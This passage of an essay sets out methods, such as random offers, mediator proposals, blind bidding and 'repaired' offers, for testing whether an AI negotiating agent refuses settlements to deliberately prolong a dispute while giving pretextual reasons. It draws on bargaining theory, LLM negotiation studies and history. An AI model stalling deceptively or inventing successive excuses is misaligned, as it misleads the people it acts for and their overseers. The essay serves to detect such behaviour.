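Each agent played 1,800 negotiations, 100 for every combination of three situations and six kinds of counterpart. The first situation had a zone of possible agreement, the second had a zone and a counterpart in more of a hurry, and the third had no zone. Zhang and colleagues used the same random seeds for all 13 models, so every model faced the same limits, levels of urgency and opening positions.

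Zhang and colleagues' design would need some changes for a counterfactual offer test. They ran each negotiation once at temperature zero, which suits a comparison of models but cannot produce an acceptance curve. Their program never offers more than its own limit, so to exceed a demand of 100, a tester would have to set the limit above 100 or override the rule. None of their agents had a reason to prolong the negotiation, so the tester would have to give some of them one. The negotiations with no zone of possible agreement could also be useful, since a sincere agent should eventually leave them while a prolonger has a reason to keep talking.

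Zhang and colleagues also found that all 13 models captured less of the available gains when the counterpart's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when the messages were neutral. The loss ranged from about 1% to 6% of the gains. An agent might therefore refuse an offer of 110 because the message sent with it sounds irritable, so every copy of the agent should receive the same message.

### Revealing the counterpart's type

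TERMS-Bench includes a condition in which the agent learns the counterpart's true type before bargaining. A tester can limit the information effect in the same way, because an agent that already knows what the manufacturer can pay learns little more about that from an offer.

In the earlier example, the claimant thought there was a 20% chance that the manufacturer was rich. Holding out was worth 70 to the claimant before the offer of 110 and 130 after it. If the tester reveals at the start that the manufacturer can pay 200, holding out is worth 130 both before and after the offer.

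Once the agent knows the manufacturer's type, the offer no longer changes its beliefs, but 110 is less than the 130 it could expect from holding out. An agent with this information would probably also have demanded more than 100. The tester therefore has to reveal the type first, ask for a new demand and then offer more than that. If the agent asks for 150, an offer of 155 exceeds both the demand and the 130. The revealed type must also fit the offer, because an agent told that the manufacturer can pay only 90 has good reason to be puzzled by an offer of 110.

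How much an agent's information changes the baseline depends on the model. *Who Should Know What?* compares ten models that sometimes knew the other side's exact values and sometimes had only a rough indication. In auctions, sellers running on all ten models asked for more above their costs when they had exact values. In bargaining limited to six messages, GPT-5.1 demanded a larger share than before in 76.5% of last possible offers when it knew the other side's value, and in 40% when it knew only that a profitable deal existed. Under the same limit and with exact values, Claude Opus 5.5 reached fairly even agreements. Control agents therefore need to receive the same information as the agents under test.

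Exact information can also remove refusals caused by uncertainty. Grok 4.7's agreement rate in the six-message negotiations rose from 80% to 100% when both sides knew the exact values, although they divided the gains much less evenly. If an agent stops refusing once it knows the type, uncertainty explains its earlier refusals better than a wish to prolong the conflict does.

If the negotiator keeps refusing, it may simply be bad at using the information. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between each model's results and those of a near-optimal reference policy, then checked how much of it disappeared when the model knew the type. The whole gap disappeared for Claude Opus 4.7, but 98% of it remained for GPT-4o-mini. Cosentino and colleagues found that the better-informed side in their car sales often made the concessions that got it the least in return. A control group running on the same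 model should show the same weaknesses.

The agent still has some things to learn after it is told the manufacturer's type. It may know the manufacturer's limit and urgency but not how quickly the manufacturer concedes, and a sudden offer of 110 is evidence about that. The agent may also wonder whether the money will arrive or whether somebody is testing it.

### Random offers

The tester can also choose the offer at random and tell the agent so. The tester might announce that a computer will draw one payment between 80 and 140, with every amount equally likely, and that a third party has already set the money aside. The computer then draws 110.

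A rich manufacturer is no more likely than a poor one to produce this number, so the agent should still put the chance that the manufacturer is rich at 20%. Holding out is therefore still worth 70, and a sincere claimant accepts the 110. If the supplier also gains 60 from delay, refusing is worth 130, so its agent turns the offer down. The offer therefore distinguishes the two agents, which would both have refused it if the manufacturer had chosen the figure.

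The test needs the third party's money. If the manufacturer had to pay whatever the computer draws, a poor manufacturer could not agree to a draw that might come out at 140. A rich one that agreed would therefore reveal its wealth before the computer drew a number.

The agent must also believe the announcement. If it thinks there is a probability *d* that the manufacturer secretly picked the number, holding out is worth 70 + 60*d*. A sincere agent should then accept 110 unless *d* is above two thirds, so the method can tolerate a fair amount of doubt. It is more sensitive to the prospect of a second draw. An agent that anticipates another draw from the same range can expect 110 on average, or 105 after paying 5 to wait, and will refuse anything below 105. The tester should announce a single draw and keep to it.

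Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, found that participants in a bargaining game accepted unequal divisions more often when a computer had generated them at random than when another participant had proposed them. The usual explanation is that people resent an unfair offer less when nobody chose it. This complicates the test, because a random offer gives the agent no information about how much the manufacturer can pay and may also remove the agent's resentment. If an agent refuses 110 from the manufacturer but accepts a random 110, the cause could be either the missing information or the reduced resentment.

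A spiteful agent will also hold out for much more when a third party pays, as in the earlier insurer case. A lottery in the middle of a commercial dispute is unusual enough to make an agent suspect a test.

### Mediators' proposals

Courts already use a procedure that hides some of what an offer would normally reveal. The SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee's *Mediator's Proposals* (2022), a tip sheet for mediators at a federal court in New York, describes it. When talks have stalled, the mediator proposes a settlement to both sides, and each tells the mediator in confidence whether it accepts. If both accept, they have a deal. Otherwise, the mediator tells them only that there is no deal and never discloses who accepted, so neither side weakens its bargaining position by saying yes.

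The procedure suits deadlocks in which both sides want to settle but neither wants to move first. *A Mediator's Private Whisper Can Break a Million-Dollar Deadlock* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), a mediator's account, attributes such deadlocks less to stubbornness than to calculation, as each side waits to see whether the other will budge. A negotiator that is deliberately prolonging the conflict has no use for protection against moving first, so it should still refuse the offer.

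A sincere agent may refuse too, even if the mediator knows nothing about the manufacturer's finances. Suppose the mediator proposes 110, which a rich manufacturer would accept and a poor one could not. If the claimant's agent accepts, it has a 20% chance of getting the 110. If there is no deal, it concludes that the manufacturer is poor and goes to court for 60. Accepting is therefore worth

0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 60 = 70.

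If the agent refuses, it learns nothing and can still hold out for 160, a strategy that is also worth 70. The agent is indifferent to an offer of 110 and should accept anything higher. This threshold is well above 70 because the agent's acceptance takes effect only when the manufacturer is rich, and a rich manufacturer might have paid 160.

The table compares the claimant's best responses under these procedures, assuming that both rich and poor manufacturers would accept a mediator's proposal of up to 90 and that the mediator's figure carries no information.

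| Who or what chooses the offer | 80 | 100 | 115 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | accepts | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| A mediator | accepts | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| An announced random draw | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| An announced random draw, when delay is worth an extra 60 to the supplier | refuses | refuses | refuses | accepts |

In practice, the mediator's figure usually carries information. The SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee describes it as an estimate of what the case might settle for now, and the mediator has normally spoken to both sides in private. An agent could reasonably infer from a proposal of 110 that the manufacturer has hinted it would pay that much.

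Mediators also have different aims from testers. The amount a mediator proposes typically leaves both sides somewhat unhappy, so it will rarely beat the claimant's stated demand and is more useful for testing an estimated reservation value. Making the proposal is almost always the mediator's last step in a case, so the tester gets only one point on the acceptance curve.

The manufacturer can learn the agent's answer only by accepting the proposal. As Advocate Magazine's *Mediator settlement proposals* points out, if one side in a two-party case accepts and there is no deal, it knows the other side refused. But according to the tip sheet, a failed proposal is confidential, so the manufacturer could not bring up the refusal elsewhere in the lawsuit.

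### Blind bidding

Both sides see the figure in a mediator's proposal, but blind bidding hides that too. In *Settlement Escrows*, Gertner and Miller (1994) propose that the parties to a lawsuit send secret offers to a neutral agent. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint between the two figures. Otherwise, the agent reveals nothing, not even whether anyone made an offer.

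A tester could have the manufacturer submit an offer of 110 that the supplier's agent never sees, so the agent can't infer from it that the manufacturer is rich. The agent then submits its own demand, and the case settles if that demand is 110 or less.

Gertner and Miller acknowledge that secrecy reduces what each party can infer but doesn't eliminate it. A party that makes a reasonable offer and hears nothing can conclude that the other side wanted more. For example, if the supplier's agent demands 100 and gets no settlement, it can infer that the manufacturer is probably poor. But an agent that refuses to cooperate by making an impossible demand learns nothing from the lack of a settlement.

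They also expect the procedure to help less when a party wants its day in court or a reputation for toughness. If blind bidding resolves a dispute that open offers could not, a tester could therefore infer that the agent was probably worried about what its concessions would reveal. *Settlement escrows (2004)*, an experiment based on their model, found that adding the procedure significantly raised settlement rates when one side had information the other lacked.

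The main weakness is that the agent's demand affects the price. Suppose the supplier would otherwise go to court for 60, and its agent thinks the manufacturer's secret offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 130. If the agent demands *D*, its expected gain over going to court is

[(130 − *D*)(*D* − 60) + (130 − *D*)²/4] / 70.

An honest demand of 60 gives an expected gain of 17.5, while the best demand, about 83, gives 23.3. Even a sincere agent should therefore exaggerate its demand by about 23, and will miss a third of the deals that would have been better than going to court. A failure to settle shows that the agent demanded more than the manufacturer offered, but not that the agent would have refused the offer if it had seen it.

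Changing the rules may not fix this. Thiessen and Holt say that people hold back more when they expect an even split, so their software gives a larger share of the overlap to whichever side moved less in the last session. In their example, the claimant's secret demand fell from $55,000 to $48,000 and the insurer's secret offer rose from $40,000 to $54,000. The claimant moved half as far, so the settlement was $52,000 rather than the midpoint of $51,000. This rewards reasonable early bids, but an agent's own bids still affect what it receives.

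In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) added a bonus for settling. When the bonus was large enough, honest bids were the best choice whatever the other side did, but people still exaggerated. Models differ in how honestly they bid. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions in which bidders could do no better than to bid what the item was worth to them. One model bid that value in all 30 trials, while the other came close but bid it exactly in only 3.3%. A tester would therefore need to check how the agent's model bids before interpreting its secret demands.

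### Testing in the laboratory and in a live dispute

Laboratory offers cost almost nothing and copies of the agent do not learn from one another, but the agent may not treat a staged dispute as it would a real one. A live test removes that doubt, but the manufacturer has to honour its offer. If it offers 110 to an agent that would have taken 86, it overpays by 24. Withdrawing the offer after the agent accepts would spoil the settlement and give other agents good reason to refuse future offers. The manufacturer therefore cannot safely offer more than it is willing to pay, which rules out most of the very generous offers that would be informative in a simulation. It also usually can't copy the supplier's agent, and every offer becomes part of the negotiation's history.

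Repeated offers are especially risky. Suppose the manufacturer offers 80, then 95, then 110. The agent may notice that each refusal brings another 15. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that this will continue and a 20% chance that the talks will collapse, and another month costs 3, then refusing an offer *x* is worth

0.8(*x* + 15) + 0.2 × 60 − 3 = 0.8*x* + 21.

Refusing is worth more than *x* until the offer reaches 105, so the agent would accept 110. But if the two increases have raised its confidence in another increase to 90%, refusing is worth 0.9*x* + 16.5, and the agent should hold out until the offer reaches 165, which is more than the 130 the manufacturer can pay. By looking for the agent's price in small steps, the manufacturer has taught an agent that was willing to settle to expect higher offers when it refuses.

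No study seems to have tested this effect directly in AI negotiators, but there is related research on arbitration, in which an outsider imposes a settlement if talks fail. *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) cites field evidence that negotiators have more disputes when arbitration is available and fewer as they gain experience. What happens after a refusal may therefore affect how often people refuse, although arbitration differs in many ways from a series of rising offers.

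A manufacturer can limit the damage by deciding on one offer in advance, giving it an expiry date and not improving it just because the agent refuses. This gives only one observation, but a company with many similar claims could randomly assign them offers of 95, 105 and 110, show each agent a single offer, and estimate an acceptance curve from the whole group. The curve would describe a typical agent, so it would help the company judge whether one refusal is unusual, but it wouldn't reveal the motive behind it. The method also fails if the agents share information, which is quite likely if one provider runs them all, because an agent offered 95 will soon find out that another got 110.

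## When is it rational to refuse an offer better than one's own demand?

Suppose the supplier's agent can learn nothing from the offer, because it already knows what the manufacturer can pay and what a court would probably award, and a computer drew the figure of 110 at random. The agent may still have a good reason to refuse. For example, it may doubt that the manufacturer will keep its side of the bargain, or it may have no authority to sign.

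For each such reason, some change to the offer ought to remove it. A **repaired offer** is a second offer that makes only this change. If the agent says it can't rely on being paid, the manufacturer can put the 110 in escrow and offer it again. The agent should then accept if that was its real reason for refusing.

These reasons matter more as a dispute gets longer. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that uncertainty often explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side tends to know how strong and determined the other is. An agent ten months into a dispute also has less left to learn, so its refusals need another explanation.

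### Doubts about performance

A **commitment problem** arises when both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but at least one of them would have reason to break the deal afterwards. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. More information would not help, because they already understand each other perfectly.

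The settlement might require the supplier to give up its claim when it signs but let the manufacturer pay 60 days later, after it has got what it wanted. A court would normally enforce the debt, so the supplier's worry about not being paid is most reasonable if the manufacturer is close to bankruptcy or based somewhere the supplier can't easily sue. By the earlier arithmetic, the supplier is justified in refusing 110 if the risk of default is above 23%.

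Escrow is the simplest fix. The manufacturer deposits the 110 with a third party, which releases it when the supplier signs. A bank guarantee serves much the same purpose. Both cost the manufacturer little if it intends to pay.

The two sides could also carry out the deal in stages. Suppose the supplier gives up a fifth of its claim before each of five payments of 22. If the manufacturer defaults on the first payment, the supplier keeps four fifths of its claim. If it pays until the last one and then defaults, the supplier has still collected 88, slightly more than the 85 it could expect from further talks. Staging limits the loss but leaves the manufacturer tempted to skip the final payment, so escrow is the better test. Staging also requires steps small enough that no single one is decisive, which rules it out for the gunslingers, since one betrayal would be fatal.

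### Settlements that weaken the agent later

A deal can also be unsafe because it changes what each side can demand next. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to a war that, in Fearon's view, both sides clearly wished to avoid.

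Powell shows when this kind of problem makes a deal impossible even though both sides know everything. Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer also trade with each other and split the trade's value, which is 100 this year and 100 next year. If they break off now, the supplier can secure 125 in total by selling elsewhere and the manufacturer can secure 45, so 30 of the 200 is lost. By next year, however, the manufacturer will have trained a second supplier and could secure 85 of that year's 100 without a deal.

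Today, the manufacturer can credibly offer at most all of this year's 100 and 15 of next year's. That total of 115 is less than 125, so the supplier breaks off. A split of 140 to 60 would have been better for both, but the manufacturer would have to hand over 40 next year, when it would no longer have a reason to give up more than 15.

Powell's general condition for such a breakdown is

*δM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

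*M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting, *B* is the value of everything they have to divide, and *δ* discounts the future. The left-hand side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right-hand side measures what the two would save by not fighting. In the example, with no discounting, the shift is 85 − 45 = 40 and the saving is 200 − 170 = 30.

The supplier's agent might refuse 110 if the open claim is the supplier's only leverage in the wider relationship, because settling would leave the supplier with none when its contract comes up for renewal. The manufacturer could address this risk by adding a binding renewal on present terms, with a penalty for breaking it. It could also agree not to train the second supplier. Fearon points out that a rising state may similarly gain by limiting its own new strength, if doing so prevents an attack on it.

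Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the argument to relations between people and future AI systems with broadly human abilities. If the systems' capabilities keep growing, both sides can expect the terms of any bargain to change, so the bargain is hard to trust. One remedy Goldstein proposes is to cap that growth.

A tester should check whether this reason is consistent with the agent's own demand. Settling for 100 would have exposed the supplier just as much as settling for 110, so an agent that had thought about renewal should have asked for a guarantee at the start. The refusal makes sense only if the agent overlooked the problem then or circumstances have changed since.

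The agent may say that the thing in dispute can't be divided. Suppose both companies claim sole ownership of a patent. Powell argues that such disputes are really commitment problems too. If a trial would give each side a 50% chance of winning, both would do better to toss a coin and save the legal costs, but the loser may not honour the result. Binding arbitration solves this problem, provided the loser can't go to court afterwards.

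### Commitment between AI systems

Very capable AI systems might be better than people at making binding promises. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) introduces a series of essays on conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI). *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton) explains how agents that maximize expected utility could reach an outcome worse for all of them than some available deal. They may have private information and a reason to hide it, be unable to commit to peace, or fail to coordinate, for instance because each has already committed itself to demands the other can't accept.

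The essay describes ways around the first two problems. An agent could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it to check its commitments, or the two could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. For example, the supplier's agent might examine a copy of the software that controls the manufacturer's payments. If the agent declined an available inspection, its claim to distrust the manufacturer would be less convincing.

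Clifton doubts that these methods will always be available. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can design transparent successors, and verifying a complex agent's intentions may take too much computation. Better commitment can also do harm, because an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats.

Clifton's account also helps interpret offers above the demand. An agent that has locked itself into accepting nothing below 100 can still take 110. So can what Clifton calls an *unforgiving* agent, which would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. While the manufacturer is offering 80, this agent may be impossible to distinguish from a spiteful one. Once the manufacturer meets the agent's preferred terms in full, an unforgiving agent should settle, but a sufficiently spiteful one may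 not.

### Reputation and precedent

A negotiator may refuse a good offer because other people are watching. Fearon notes that a state might choose a costly war if a deal would lead other states to think it unwilling to fight. A small country may even fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to conquer.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain how such a refusal can be rational even when the series of opponents has a known end. They start from a puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the market. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share. Everyone can foresee this, which makes fighting in the second-last town pointless, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.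 But if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store prefers to fight, it has a reason to fight early on to keep them unsure.

Suppose the supplier has twelve other customers who might cancel orders. Its agent has asked for 100 and can expect 85 from further talks, and the manufacturer offers 90. If the agent accepts, each of the other customers will learn that it gives way and will pay 2 less in any future dispute. The 90 is then worth only 66 to the supplier, so the agent should refuse.

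The argument doesn't apply to an offer of 110, because customers who learn that the supplier asked for 100 and got 110 have no reason to think it is soft.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) presents a formal model in which each side might be an obstinate type that always demands a fixed share, rejects anything less and accepts anything at least as good. Ordinary negotiators imitate this type, and each waits for the other to give in.

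To apply their equations to the supplier's case, suppose the supplier insists on 100 and the manufacturer on 80. Compared with going to court, the supplier gains 20 by giving in and 40 if the manufacturer gives in. If each week of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5%, waiting costs the supplier 1 a week. It is willing to wait only if the manufacturer has at least a 5% chance of giving in each week, since 0.05 × (40 − 20) = 1. The manufacturer, which would pay up to 130, gains 30 by giving in and 50 if the supplier does. Waiting costs it 1.5 a week, so it is willing to wait only if the supplier has at least a 7.5% chance of giving in each week.

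If each side starts with a 10% chance of being obstinate, then in equilibrium the manufacturer gives in immediately 54% of the time. Otherwise the deadlock can last up to about 31 weeks, after which only obstinate negotiators are left. Two sides that both want to settle can therefore refuse each other for more than half a year. But an obstinate supplier would accept an offer of 110, and so would a supplier imitating one, because refusing would reveal that it wasn't obstinate.

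People have used this tactic in the laboratory. When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran Abreu and Gul's game as an experiment in *Bargaining and reputation*, participants imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced.

Reputation can still matter when an offer exceeds the demand. Other customers might hear that the supplier settled but not how much it received, and conclude that it is afraid of court. If that cost the supplier 4 with each of the twelve, an offer of 110 would be worth only 62, and the agent should refuse it. A confidentiality clause would make the offer worth accepting. Even with a 10% chance of a leak, the expected loss would fall to about 5, and the offer would be worth about 105.

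If the supplier fears that the manufacturer itself will exploit a settlement in their other disputes, the manufacturer could also remove the repeated play by offering one agreement that covers all their disputes. In a simulation, the tester can tell some copies of the agent that the supplier is about to close and will have no further disputes. Copies that were protecting a reputation should become more willing to settle.

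Making the offer confidential would not help if the supplier wants a public precedent, because a secret payment of any size would defeat that purpose. The manufacturer would have to publish the settlement or offer a judgment entered in open court by agreement. If the agent first refuses because the deal would be public and then refuses because it would be secret, the tester should ask it to choose between a public deal and a secret one.

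### Values that money does not replace

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports the experiments behind the finding, mentioned earlier, that money can make a peace deal less acceptable. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed the compromises described. Some also said they would never trade the issue for peace, however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

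Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical deal. In the basic version of one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, take in no refugees and live beside a Palestinian state. The second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Since the basic deal already excluded refugees, this concession was symbolic. The researchers then measured anger or disgust at the deal and support for violence against it.

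Adding a material benefit to a deal, either money or a life free from violence, made the non-absolutists less hostile, as ordinary bargaining theory predicts, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence.

Symbolic concessions worked better. They roughly halved the odds that Palestinian students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters. They did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, which makes it less likely that people took the concession as a sign that the other side would keep its word.

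Many of the comparisons used one-tailed tests, and one of them, on settlers' support for violence, was still not significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also measured attitudes to hypothetical deals rather than decisions about real ones, and no deal gave participants everything they wanted. The experiments therefore show that raising the payment can backfire, but not how often people refuse terms better than their own demands.

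A negotiator may also name the symbolic concession it needs. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that Israel should apologize for the events of 1948 before talks about the right of return, and a retired Israeli general who said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. But a negotiator that is stalling could name a condition it expects the other side to reject, so the other side can test whether it is sincere only by meeting the condition.

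In a damages claim, an apology is the obvious symbolic repair. The legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked more than 550 people about settlement talks in a hypothetical injury case. According to the Illinois News Bureau, apologies generally reduced the amount people demanded, and apologies that accepted fault worked better than expressions of sympathy. *Apologies and settlement levers* (2006) reports similar results but adds that the wording of the apology and the circumstances of the injury may matter a good deal.

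An apology may not help if it carries little risk for the person making it. Some American states have tried to encourage settlements by passing laws that stop claimants from using an apology as evidence in court. *Why do apology laws fail* (2021) cites several studies which found that these laws led to fewer settlements and more trials. One possible reason is that a protected apology exposes the defendant to less risk and so means less to the claimant. The manufacturer's repaired offer should therefore include a signed admission of fault that the supplier can show to others, rather than a private expression of regret.

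The tester should keep the payment at 110 when adding the admission, and should also try a higher payment of 140 without it. An agent whose owner wants vindication should respond more to the admission than to the money. An agent that gains from delay should ignore the admission but may accept the 140. Ginges and colleagues' three versions of each deal are a good model for this comparison.

If nobody knows what the agent values, the tester can vary several terms at once. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used this approach with representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians. Of 256 possible deals, both groups preferred 55 to the status quo. Deals that included freedom of movement, access to holy sites and prisoner releases generally did better than those offering an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains. A tester who relied on the best-known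 public demands might have missed the better deals.

No repair to an offer will be enough for some people. *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could well backfire and that businesslike negotiations over such conflicts would probably fail. A flat acceptance curve from such a party doesn't necessarily mean that it wants the fighting to continue.

### Limits on what the agent may sign

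An agent acting for someone else may want to accept an offer but lack the authority to do so. The supplier may have authorized its agent to settle for money but not to give up claims over future orders. The tester can check this by sending the full offer to the supplier for approval. If the supplier approves and the agent then signs, the agent refused earlier because it lacked authority. If the supplier says no, the agent is not the one prolonging the dispute, and the tester has to examine the supplier's reasons instead.

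Lack of authority can also be an excuse, as it was when the false negotiators sent representatives who could not sign. A tester should therefore ask the supplier for a decision by a fixed date. An agent that keeps promising to consult its owner but never passes the offer on differs from one that is waiting for an answer.

The offer may also contain a term that the agent should reject. Suppose the order was for brake parts and the settlement forbids the supplier to discuss defects in them. An agent that refuses because drivers could be hurt is behaving well, and it should still refuse if the manufacturer raises the payment to 300. The manufacturer can fix the offer by removing the clause, or by allowing the supplier to report safety problems, while keeping the payment at 110. The same applies to unlawful terms.

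A duty to a third party can block an otherwise lawful settlement. If a bank has lent the supplier money against the claim, the supplier may need the bank's consent to give up the claim. The manufacturer can make the offer conditional on that consent and ask the bank for it directly.

An agent may also follow a policy of not rewarding threats. Suppose the manufacturer offers 50 and says that, unless the supplier signs, it will tell the trade press that the supplier's parts are unreliable. The story would cost the supplier 40, so going to court is now worth only 20. If only this case mattered, the agent should take the 50. But if it ignores the threat and compares 50 with the 60 that court was worth before the threat, it will refuse, and other customers will have less reason to make similar threats.

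This policy doesn't justify refusing 110. The agent would have accepted 110 if nobody had made a threat, so accepting it now doesn't reward the manufacturer for the threat. An agent with a cruder rule, such as never signing anything while a threat stands, would refuse. The manufacturer can make the offer acceptable to that agent by withdrawing the threat and presenting the same terms again.

Refusing a threat is risky because the other side may carry it out. Clifton describes a proposal called *surrogate goals*, in which designers make an AI system respond to a threat of some harmless act as it would to a threat against what its overseer really values. A threatener could then threaten the harmless act instead, and little would be lost if the agent refused and the threat were carried out.

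### A sequence of repaired offers

The table lists each reason with its repair. The last column gives the conditions under which that reason could explain refusing an offer better than the stated demand.

| The agent's reason | Repair | When it could explain refusing 110 after asking for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It has no authority to sign | The supplier decides | Until the supplier has answered |
| A term is harmful or unlawful, or needs someone else's consent | Remove the term or get the consent | If the agent's own proposal did not have the same fault |
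| The manufacturer is making a threat | Withdraw the threat | Only if the agent refuses every deal made under threat |
| The manufacturer may not pay | Escrow, a guarantee or staged payments | If payment is really uncertain |
| Settling weakens the supplier later | Guarantee future terms or limit the manufacturer's new power | If the agent overlooked this or circumstances changed |
| Other customers will take advantage | Confidentiality, or one deal covering all disputes | Mainly if others learn of the deal but not the amount |
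| Money does not replace what the supplier wants | An admission or other symbolic concession | If the demand left it out |

In a live dispute, it makes sense to first ensure that the agent has the authority to sign and that the offer contains no terms it can't accept, because rejecting a deal it can't sign doesn't show whether it wants to settle. Doubts about payment come next, since escrow is cheap. Larger concessions, such as an admission of fault or a guaranteed contract, can wait until the agent has given some reason to think they matter.

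The tester should keep each repair in place when adding the next. Otherwise, an agent that doubts the payment and also wants an admission would refuse both an offer that only guarantees the payment and one that only adds the admission, and both of its reasons would look false.

If the tester can copy the agent, they can start by giving one group of 100 copies the offer with every repair. Each of the other groups gets the offer with one repair missing. If the first group accepts and the group without escrow refuses, doubt about payment was an obstacle. If the first group still refuses, none of these reasons explains its behavior, and the tester can skip the other groups.

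The tester also needs to control for the effect of asking twice. Some copies should receive the original offer again, and others a change unrelated to the agent's reason for refusing, such as payment through a different bank. If 20% of copies accept the repeated offer, 25% accept the irrelevant change and 85% accept the escrow, the escrow had an effect beyond that of asking again. If all three figures are near 85%, the agent probably just reconsidered.

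The manufacturer should avoid raising the price along with the repair. An increase would make it unclear which change led the agent to accept, and might teach the agent that refusing leads to better offers. Even a repair at the same price can teach this if it gives the agent something valuable. It is therefore better to ask the agent for a complete list of its objections before changing anything, and then answer all the reasonable ones in a single offer.

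### Can a determined agent always find another reason?

One objection is that the agent can keep giving new reasons to refuse. If the manufacturer provides escrow, the agent can ask for an admission of fault, and once it gets that, it can cite concerns about next year's contract. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, so the tester might keep revising the offer without ever showing that the agent is deliberately prolonging the conflict.

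But an agent whose stated reason was true should usually settle once a change to the offer removes that reason. If it gives a new reason after each such repair, that is evidence of deliberate prolongation. Suppose an agent that is deliberately prolonging the dispute finds another reason after 90% of repairs, while a sincere agent does so after 20% because it really has another difficulty. Each new reason then multiplies the odds of deliberate prolongation by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

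That calculation treats each repair as an independent test, which overstates the evidence of insincerity. A sincere agent that gives one fresh reason for refusing may have many difficulties, or may tend to repeat its last decision and explain it afterwards. Its chance of giving another might rise from 20% to 50% after the first fresh reason, and to 70% after the second.

| Fresh reasons given | Probability of prolongation if sincere agents always have a 20% chance of giving another | Probability if their chance rises from 20% to 50% to 70% |
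|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 52% | 30% |
| 3 | 83% | 35% |

Under the less generous assumption, prolongation is still less likely than not after an agent gives three new reasons for refusing. The tester can check which column is more accurate by putting control agents through the same sequence of repairs and counting how often they raise new objections. Without those figures, the tester may overestimate how strongly a long series of objections indicates prolongation.

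The content and timing of a new reason for refusing also matter. If a court ruling last week changed the supplier's position, the agent could not have mentioned it earlier. A confidentiality concern deserves more suspicion if it was just as relevant in the first week and the agent left it off a list it called complete. Some late objections will still be honest, because a lawyer may notice a faulty clause only when the document is ready to sign. The tester could allow one late objection and examine the second more closely.

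An agent that wants to settle also has a reason to help remove obstacles to a deal. If escrow is unavailable, it might suggest a bank guarantee, and if it can't sign, it can name the person who can. The tester can ask the agent to draft a document it would sign today, then have the manufacturer sign it. This prevents the agent from blaming the manufacturer's wording, although an agent that wants to prolong the conflict can still write impossible terms or back out of a reasonable draft.

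A careful prolonger would do better to cite a concern that nobody can resolve. It could say that it fears what the manufacturer will do in ten years, or that only an apology from a former chief executive who has since died would satisfy the supplier. The Finns sincerely raised such a concern in 1939, when no outside power could have guaranteed Stalin's good behavior. In these cases the test can't distinguish an honest refusal from a pretext, and the tester has to look for independent evidence that the concern is sincere.

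## What happened when states, employers and litigants were offered what they had asked for?

Governments, employers and litigants have turned down terms close to their own demands. Historians and judges have examined some of these refusals using diplomatic files, sworn testimony and other evidence that a tester would rarely have, and they still disagree about several. Often the offer met most of the demand but left out a part that a distrustful recipient would have needed.

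### Serbia's reply to Austria-Hungary, 1914

On 23 July 1914, a few weeks after the assassination of the heir to its throne, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum. Among other things, Serbia had to disown the campaign to unite the southern Slavs, remove anti-Austrian agitators from its army and civil service, and let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in its inquiry into the killing.

Serbia replied two days later. In a telegram reproduced in the World War I Document Archive's *Reply of Serbian Government to the Austro-Hungarian Note* (1914), the Serbian government said it would accept the demands as far as possible. It trusted that this would satisfy the Austrians "unless they are determined to make war at all costs", which is roughly the reasoning behind a counterfactual offer test. According to an abridged text from the Chino Valley Unified School District, Serbia agreed to act against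 arms smuggling across the border but refused to admit Austro-Hungarian agents to the inquiry, saying this would violate its constitution.

The Serbian prime minister, Pashitch (1914), delivered the reply at 5.45 p.m. The Austro-Hungarian envoy said he would compare it with his instructions. By the time Pashitch got back to his ministry, the envoy had sent a note saying he was not satisfied and would leave Belgrade that evening with his whole staff. Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

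Such a quick answer suggests that Vienna had decided in advance to reject anything short of full acceptance. A government that wanted war would do that, but so would one that sincerely wanted all its demands met.

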